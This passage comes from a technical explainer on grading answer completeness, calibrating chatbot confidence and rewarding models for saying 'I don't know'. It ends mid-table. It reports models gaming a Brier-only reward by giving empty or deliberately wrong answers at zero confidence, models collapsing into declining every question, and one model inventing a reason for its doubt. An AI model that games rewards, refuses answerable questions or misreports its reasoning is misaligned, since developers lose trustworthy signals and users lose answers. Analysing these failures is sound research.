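With Gemini 1.5 Flash, this method had an F-score of 0.86 on questions with lists as answers, compared with 0.52 when the same model matched everything in a single prompt. With the single prompt, the model often paired an item on the list with itself instead of with something in the answer. On experts' questions with answers in paragraphs, the scores were closer, at 0.53 and 0.42. The labels treated as correct came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ardestani and colleagues chose it because it agreed well with their own judgements on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets.

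Dejl and colleagues, by contrast, had good results with a single prompt. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two papers used different data and Gemini 1.5 Flash is an older model than some of the judges Dejl and colleagues used. A tester would learn more by trying both methods on a few dozen answers graded by a person.

Human graders and models sometimes disagreed about how much of a fact an answer must include. One answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which was in the reference. The human graders accepted it, but the models rejected it. Another item required an answer both to communicate conflicts between values and to explain the basis of professional ideals. The answer did only the first, and the human graders were again more lenient. GAMUT's half credit makes these disagreements less severe, but the judge then has to decide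 which answers qualify for it.

### Who decides what is important

Importance ratings can reverse the ranking of two answers. Answer A in the warfarin example covers all six points but puts two hours between doses instead of four, and answer B omits the warning. Suppose two panels of pharmacists use GAMUT's scoring, with no Context items. Panel 1 rates the warning Answer-Critical and the other five points Valuable. Panel 2 also rates the time between doses Answer-Critical, because too short a gap could do harm.

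| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 78 | 11 |
| Answer B | 27 | 58 |

Both panels are being reasonable, but they disagree about which answer is better. Some of these differences will average out over many questions with about 15 checks each, unless the panels disagree consistently, for instance if one always treats warnings as essential and the other treats them as background. A tester can check for this by having two specialists assign the tiers separately and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

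### Rubrics drafted by models

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search the web and draft the rubrics. A small team at Meta then revised them in two rounds, because ordinary annotators couldn't improve on the drafts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge, and it ranked first among the models tested. Gemini models took three of the top four places.

Chen and colleagues tested for bias by grading all the answers again with Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking was identical and no score moved by more than 1.8 points, which makes favouritism in the grading unlikely. This test doesn't rule out bias in the rubrics, since both judges used the same ones. If a model produces certain facts more readily than others, those facts are likely to appear in both the rubrics it drafts and the answers it gives. Human revision should reduce this, but people who edit a draft may not notice missing facts. A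 better test would be to have a different model draft rubrics for a few hundred of the questions and see whether Gemini's lead shrinks.

The paper also says that no judge favours its own answers, but this is doubtful for the third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B. It gave every model higher marks than Gemini did, with the largest increase for itself, at 11 points, and the next largest for a smaller Qwen model. It also ranked itself above GPT-4o, while the other two judges ranked GPT-4o higher.

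### Sources with the same gap

A list extracted from documents can't include a fact that none of them mention. If a search about ibuprofen tablets returned only pages on dosage, answer B would have a recall of 100%. More pages wouldn't help if they all covered the same topics.

A model has difficulty detecting such a gap in its own work. Chen and colleagues had the model check each draft rubric and search again for missing material, but a second round of this changed little. The rubrics may have been nearly complete by then, or the same model may have kept finding the same pages. Asking a specialist to list the essential facts before seeing the rubric would help distinguish these possibilities.

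Sources can also contain false claims, and Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't consider whether a source is reliable. If one of the texts repeats a myth, an answer that leaves it out loses marks for being incomplete.

### Buying recall with length

A longer answer is likely to cover more of the facts on a list. On LongFact, Jafari and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. Qwen2.5-7B made more claims than Mistral-7B but covered fewer of the facts.

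GAMUT doesn't penalize length. It deducts points for contradictions, which discourages careless guesses about the facts in the rubric, but an answer loses nothing by adding unrequested material. To address this, a tester can set a word limit, or report recall together with precision and the number of claims. Controlling for length matters even more if a developer uses the score as a training reward, which a later section covers.

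### True answers that mislead

An answer can leave the reader with a false belief even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a model tells the person on warfarin that pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription, that many people take it without trouble, and that it works well for headaches. All of this is true, but the person will probably conclude, wrongly, that ibuprofen is safe for them.

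Models often give only one side of a disputed fact. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree and had 32 models answer them from memory. The best model gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%. Models tended to recall the account that was more common in web text.

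Whether a one-sided answer misleads anyone depends on the question. One of the questions asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. At least one must be wrong, and the better-supported date alone would be enough for most people who ask. Mentioning only one of two trials with conflicting results on whether a drug works would be much worse. The test by Pan and colleagues treats both kinds of omission alike.

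*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests assistants that look up information about buildings, is more selective. The judge is instructed to require a caveat only if leaving it out would probably mislead the user or change how they should use the answer. This rule comes closer to penalizing only the omissions that matter, but the judge has to predict how a reader will react.

Checks for individual facts also ignore emphasis. An answer could include all six facts about ibuprofen and warfarin, for a recall of 100%, but put the warning at the end of a long list of rare side effects, where few people would see it. A tester could catch this by showing the answer to several people who know nothing about the subject, asking what they would do next, and failing the answer if most of them would take the ibuprofen.

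## Teaching a model to recognise and state its uncertainty

A chatbot can warn users about a doubtful answer only if the system has some way to tell doubtful answers from sound ones. Language models contain some information about which of their answers are doubtful, but it is hard to extract in a usable form, and ordinary post-training often makes a model's stated confidence less reliable.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

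Suppose a model answers "six" when a user asks how many 200mg ibuprofen tablets an adult can take in 24 hours. A developer has several ways to estimate how likely that answer is to be right:

- Read the probability that the model computed for the token "six". This costs almost nothing, but the model may have divided its probability among "six", "6" and "1,200mg", which all mean the same thing.
- Ask the question 20 times and count how often the answer is six. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday were a strong sign of guessing. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and 20 answers cost 20 times as much as one.
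- Train a probe, a small program that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). This requires access to those numbers and a set of answers that someone has already graded.
- Ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer and may be just as unreliable.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions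 partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the probabilities the pretrained model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct, and that post-training made the match worse. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which longer reasoning could make reasoning models more overconfident, and two in which some forms of slow thinking or self-examination improved calibration.

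Damani and colleagues also compared several sources of confidence on the same answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward for correctness alone. The training questions came from a version of HotpotQA, a test in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. The table uses two measures:

- Calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and the share that are right.
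- Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests | Discrimination, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 36 points | 0.72 | 42 points | 0.60 |
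| Probe | 10 points | 0.55 | 38 points | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to predict correctness | 7 points | 0.66 | 24 points | 0.58 |

The model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so claiming 100% confidence every time would have produced a calibration error of 37 points, and the model came close to doing this. Token probabilities were almost as overconfident, but they were the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, so they could be useful for withholding the least certain answers. The probe had a low calibration error on HotpotQA, but it separated right answers from wrong ones at close to chance level. Its error was probably low because it gave most answers a confidence near the model's average accuracy.

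### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Many researchers have suspected that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up, because it learns to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

The researchers first sorted questions by how well the model knew the answers. They asked each question using ten prompts with different examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

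| Category | Model's attempts | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
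| Unknown | No attempt is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned more of the unknown facts.

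Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a formula:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Suppose half the training examples are unknown. If the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 41%. If it has learned the unknown examples too, the predicted accuracy drops to about 36%.

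The damage was worst when the training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model got 56% of highly known test questions right, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Training only on highly known facts gave a lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than training on maybe-known facts (43.6%), mainly because the maybe-known set helped the model with other facts it only half knew.

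### What later work confirmed and changed

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that the same effect appeared sooner in newer Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts.

The first of two tested remedies updates only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freezes the rest of the network. The model then learns the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts.

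The second remedy, self-distillation, allows the model to learn new facts. The developer trains the model on known facts for one pass and saves a copy. The developer then continues training on all the facts, penalising the model whenever its token probabilities move away from those of the saved copy. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model.

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts outside the training set still right |
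|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none in the data | 96% |
| Known and new facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |

The problem was milder with more realistic data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, accuracy on known facts was 79.5%, 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%, and the model also followed instructions slightly better.

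Kaplan and colleagues also propose a different explanation for the errors. New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names. Learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece caused the model to make errors about real cities such as Milan. But when they taught it facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million of them. If the model were learning a general habit of making things up, both kinds of fact should have caused errors.

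However, the experiment doesn't rule out the original suspicion, because it counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still become more willing to guess on questions it could never answer.

### Teaching "I don't know" by example

R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's own mistakes to decide which training answers should express doubt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps the training answers to questions the model gets right and changes the others to "I don't know".

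In the examples above, the model would learn to answer "Ernest Holmes" to the first question and "I don't know" to the one about Benedict. The question about Toledo District is harder to label, because the model sometimes answers Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. The labels apply only to the model that produced them, so reusing them for a larger model will teach it to decline questions it can answer.

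Jha and colleagues tried the method on Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, and then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining, which the next section covers. On competition mathematics, the original model answered nearly every problem and got 46% right. After training, it abstained on 44% of the problems, but only 39% of the answers it gave were right. That share should have risen if the model had learned to withhold the answers it was likely to get wrong.

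Using "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of training questions worked better than R-Tuning, and the model got 57% of the questions it attempted right. Jha and colleagues suspect that R-Tuning did worse because about 60% of its training questions had "I don't know" as the answer. They suggest limiting such examples to 20% or 30%. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the reinforcement learning makes it hard to isolate the effect of the labels.

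A more basic limitation is that "I don't know" doesn't distinguish a 5% chance of being right from a 45% chance. If the model gives a percentage instead, the developer can choose a confidence threshold later.

### Rewarding honest percentages

To train a model to give accurate confidence percentages, a developer needs a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence. Lower Brier scores are better, so the reward can be 1 minus the score.

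Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right.

- If the model reports 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when right and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when wrong. The average is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.
- If it reports 1.0, it earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, for an average of 0.70.

More generally, let p be the chance of being right and q the reported confidence. The expected reward is:

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

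Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Any other report lowers the expected reward by the square of the difference.

The squaring is needed to keep the model from learning to exaggerate its confidence. If the reward were 1 minus the unsquared difference, a model that is right 70% of the time would earn an average of 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1.0.

### Why the model also needs a reward for being right

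If a model honestly reports p, its chance of being right, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.79 for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, but 1 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 point for a correct answer, so the reward is 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p), the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right now has the highest expected reward.

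| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected reward from confidence alone | Expected reward with the correctness point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Eight | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Purple | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

(The last column leaves out the constant 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Models exploit the confidence reward when it is their only reward. Damani and colleagues applied it alone to a model they had already trained to answer correctly. The model's accuracy fell to zero, and it produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

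The correctness reward must also be large enough relative to the Brier penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tried doubling the penalty. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest report is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 for trying and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

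The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy the most, in relative terms, on hard questions, as the formula predicts. But the effect varied with the training data. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems and fell to about zero on another.

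The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, carries a similar risk because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. In a simple guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed, a model trained with this score and a correctness reward gave up on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, a model trained this way still tried to answer and lost only a few points of accuracy. The smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained with a similar reward did much worse on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, where its accuracy on hard questions fell to 2%. Developers should therefore check accuracy on hard questions during training, even when calibration looks excellent.

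Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose. They prove that a weighted average of those penalties over many confidence thresholds gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The reward that Damani and colleagues use is one such average.

### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

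| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its doubts. The model trained with only the correctness reward improved little when given the same instruction, with its calibration error on HotpotQA falling from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with both rewards had an error of 9 points when it skipped the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

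In one example, the three models were asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud, but all three named someone else. The original model stated 95% confidence in its answer, the model trained for correctness stated 100%, and the model trained with both rewards stated 25%. A system that showed only answers with confidence above 50% would have withheld the last model's answer.

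The method has also worked with other models, though not always as well. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 23 points, compared with 36 for the correctness reward alone.

### Unfamiliar subjects

The error averaged 21 points on the six other tests but varied widely between them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was only 6 points. On SimpleQA, which has more obscure questions, the model got 12% right and had an error of 34 points. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it got 91% right and had an error of 30 points.

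These figures imply that the model's average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model was therefore probably far too confident on the hard test and too cautious on the easy one. It seems to have learned that some questions are harder than others, but not how much harder.

Discrimination on SimpleQA was also only 0.60, so showing only the most confident answers would remove some errors but leave many. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, its calibration error on SimpleQA was 54 points. Confidence training on mathematics may not carry over to questions about medicines, so for a pharmacists' chatbot it would be safer to include medical questions in the training data and test on other medical questions.

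An extra fine-tuning stage can reduce a model's accuracy. Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 examples with detailed analyses of uncertainty. This improved its calibration but reduced its accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 50%, which suggests that this error, rather than a loss of knowledge, caused most of the drop.

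Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and add up its confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%, as it would if the model gave one date 70% and another 60%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tests.

### Newer designs

In 2026, Tan and colleagues described a family of rewards that penalise either overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily, though a model still scores best by reporting the true probability. The developer of a medical model might prefer it to err towards doubt. The models generally leaned in the expected direction, but their accuracy could fall. On one set of mathematics problems, the reward that most strongly encouraged caution led to 33% accuracy on easy questions, compared with 51% for the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

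*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help when the two differ, for instance if a model reasons badly but happens to reach a plausible date.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written percentage with a number read directly from the model. When a model writes "70%", training by reinforcement learning has to improve the percentages by trial and error. With a direct readout, the developer can calculate how to adjust the model's internal settings to reduce the calibration error. However, the user sees the number only if the surrounding software displays it.

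*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends training the model to report its confidence on every question and applying a confidence threshold only after release, because rewarding abstention directly can lead a model to decline every question.

### Whether readers understand the stated confidence

Chatbots more often express doubt in words such as "probably" than in percentages, and people interpret these words differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the people who wrote a phrase can disagree this much about its meaning, a chatbot's users probably will too.

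*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge how accurate the answers were.

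Developers can also train a model based on how listeners respond to its answers. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had a second model act as the listener, accepting or rejecting each answer. They rewarded the first model when the listener accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. In a test with human listeners, people accepted the model's wrong answers about half as often after training, and its right answers about as often as before.

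A developer can run a simpler test by showing people a few hundred answers and asking how likely each is to be right. Suppose answers with the word "probably" are right 60% of the time, but readers estimate 85%. Users will trust these answers too much, even if the model's internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. The developer could have the model state its confidence as a percentage, or keep "probably" for answers that are right about 85% of the time.

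A model's explanation of its doubt needs checking too. In the Jerlov Award example, the model that was 25% confident said that the Oceanography Society's website didn't provide the winner's name, but it had no way to look at the website. Its doubt was justified, but a reader who believed the explanation might not check the place most likely to have the answer.

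## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

A developer who wants a model to say "I don't know" can use reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer. This ternary reward has cut wrong answers by more than half in some experiments. In others, the model learned to decline every question, including those it could answer.

### How the training works

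Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt at a question with the model's other attempts:

1. The model answers the same question several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. A grader gives each attempt 1 point if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it says "I don't know".
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
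4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Developers usually add a penalty to limit how much training changes the model. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values.

The table gives the advantages for four possible groups. The last column uses a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer.

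| Eight attempts | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | "I don't know" with a right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 1 withheld, 2 wrong | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 | −1.29 |
| 2 right, 1 withheld, 5 wrong | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 withheld, 7 wrong | none | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 8 withheld | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The ternary reward encourages "I don't know" when there are more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when there are more right answers. The right-or-wrong reward never encourages it. When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

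The reward for abstaining sets how confident a model must be before answering is the better choice. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The threshold is 25% for *a* = −0.5, 50% for *a* = 0 and 75% for *a* = 0.5. A developer can also set the threshold by keeping the reward for abstaining at 0 and changing the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the test scores described earlier.

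### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. They then asked the models questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, or a mathematics problem with a number missing. Training could cut the share of these questions a model declined to answer by more than 80%. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined at most 1% of them, although the researchers had told the models to say "I don't know" when they didn't know.

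Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding the model for declining them, largely fixed this in three of the four models. Llama then declined 75% of one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and 70% of the unanswerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 90% and 99%, respectively. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 1% of the mathematics problems. On answerable problems, changes in accuracy ranged from a 2-point gain to a 5-point loss on four tests. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points on a fifth test, which has only 40 problems.

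The 99% may overstate the improvement. All the answerable test questions were mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model had also begun to decline factual questions it could answer. The method also doesn't reward the model for declining a question that has an answer it doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested a right-or-wrong reward on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions.

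| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |

Both models got more questions right and stopped abstaining. Llama had rarely abstained before, so it made fewer errors overall. Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its error rate rose by 18.5 percentage points.

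### Gains from a ternary reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on CRAG, a set of factual questions for testing systems that use retrieval. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With retrieval, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With retrieval, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
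| Without retrieval, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Without retrieval, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Without retrieval, ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With retrieval, the model trained with the ternary reward gave about 4 percentage points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. It is therefore the better choice for anyone whose confidence threshold is above about 16%.

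Wei and colleagues trained the models only on CRAG, but the gains extended to three other sets of questions. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's average error rate across all four tests fell from 61% to 13%, and its share of right answers fell from 23% to 19%. The method also reduced errors on CRAG in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model improved least, with its error rate falling from 27% to 18%, partly because it made fewer errors to begin with.

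Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is 0. But they judge this by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The last column below uses a threshold of 75%, where a wrong answer loses 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
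| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 35 | 3 |

Someone who needs answers to be at least 75% likely to be right should prefer the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for declining to answer. The developer should choose that threshold first and then the reward that matches it.

Jha and colleagues tried four rewards on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each entry gives the percentages right, wrong and withheld.

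| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A reward of −0.5 for declining gave neither model any reason to abstain, because each question had four possible answers and a blind guess also earned −0.5 on average. At 0.3, Qwen behaved much as intended, declining 41% of the questions and getting 82% of its answers right. Granite declined every question at the same setting, and chance can't explain a difference that large, even on such a small test. According to the paper's abstract, rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 avoid severe loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but this was true only of Qwen.

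Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics questions. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them, so the training program almost never had an abstention to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on none. First fine-tuning the model on examples of "I don't know", as in the previous section, gives the program some abstentions to reward.

### How a model learns to decline everything

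Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with the ternary reward. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on every question. With 128 or 256 questions per step, abstention still rose quickly and accuracy dropped early in training, but the collapse was less severe.

They attribute this to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Such groups were common early in training, and "I don't know" always has a positive advantage in them, as in the table's example with seven wrong attempts. Training therefore repeatedly pushes the model toward abstaining before it has learned to recall more answers. If the model comes to abstain on every attempt, the rewards no longer vary and learning stops.

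A poor grader can cause a similar failure. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model got about 0% of CRAG questions right and 4% wrong, and declined to answer the other 96%. This is probably because the rules rejected right answers with unexpected wording, which would teach a model to decline rather than answer.

### Why the model doesn't recover

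Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the collapse. They consider a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ (lambda) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model should then answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of its training questions, and earns 1 for a right answer and −4.5 for a wrong one. If it answers every question, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4.5 = −1.2, so it can improve its reward by answering less often. Ideally it would decline only the hard questions. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate internal setting for each question would come close to this. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to decline hard questions can also make it decline easy ones.

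Two forces should correct this. Easy questions still earn positive rewards when the model answers them, and the penalty for moving away from the original model should pull it back towards answering. But both forces weaken as the model answers less. The push towards or away from answering a question is proportional to:

P(1 − P) × [s − β(v − v₀)]

- P is the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining.
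- s is the expected reward for answering.
- v is the log-odds of answering, ln(P/(1 − P)), and v₀ is its value in the original model.
- β (beta) is the strength of the pull towards the original model.

If the model would get an easy question right 95% of the time, its expected reward for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725. The push from the reward is this value multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. If the model answers half the time, P(1 − P) is 0.25 and the push is about 0.18. If it answers once in a thousand attempts, it seldom earns the point for a correct answer, and the push is only about 0.0007. The pull towards the original model is also multiplied by P(1 − P), so it fades too.

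The collapse can look like progress because the average reward rises, in this example from −1.2 towards 0, as the model stops answering. In theory, the model can eventually recover, but this may take a very long time.

This argument holds only if answering every training question would lose points on average. Che and colleagues note that most frontier models had negative scores on AA-Omniscience in 2025, even with a penalty of only 1. The best models have improved since then, but a larger penalty or harder training questions could still make their average scores negative.

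### How group scoring changes the penalty

GRPO can also change the confidence threshold. Suppose a model has nearly stopped answering, so that a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer with reward r. The average reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r| × √7/8. The advantage of the one answer is therefore:

(r − r/8) ÷ (|r| × √7/8) = +√7 if r is positive, or −√7 if it is negative

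The size of r cancels out, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 9, and a right answer gets +2.65. The table shows the effect on a question the model has a 70% chance of getting right.

| | Right | Wrong | Average for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
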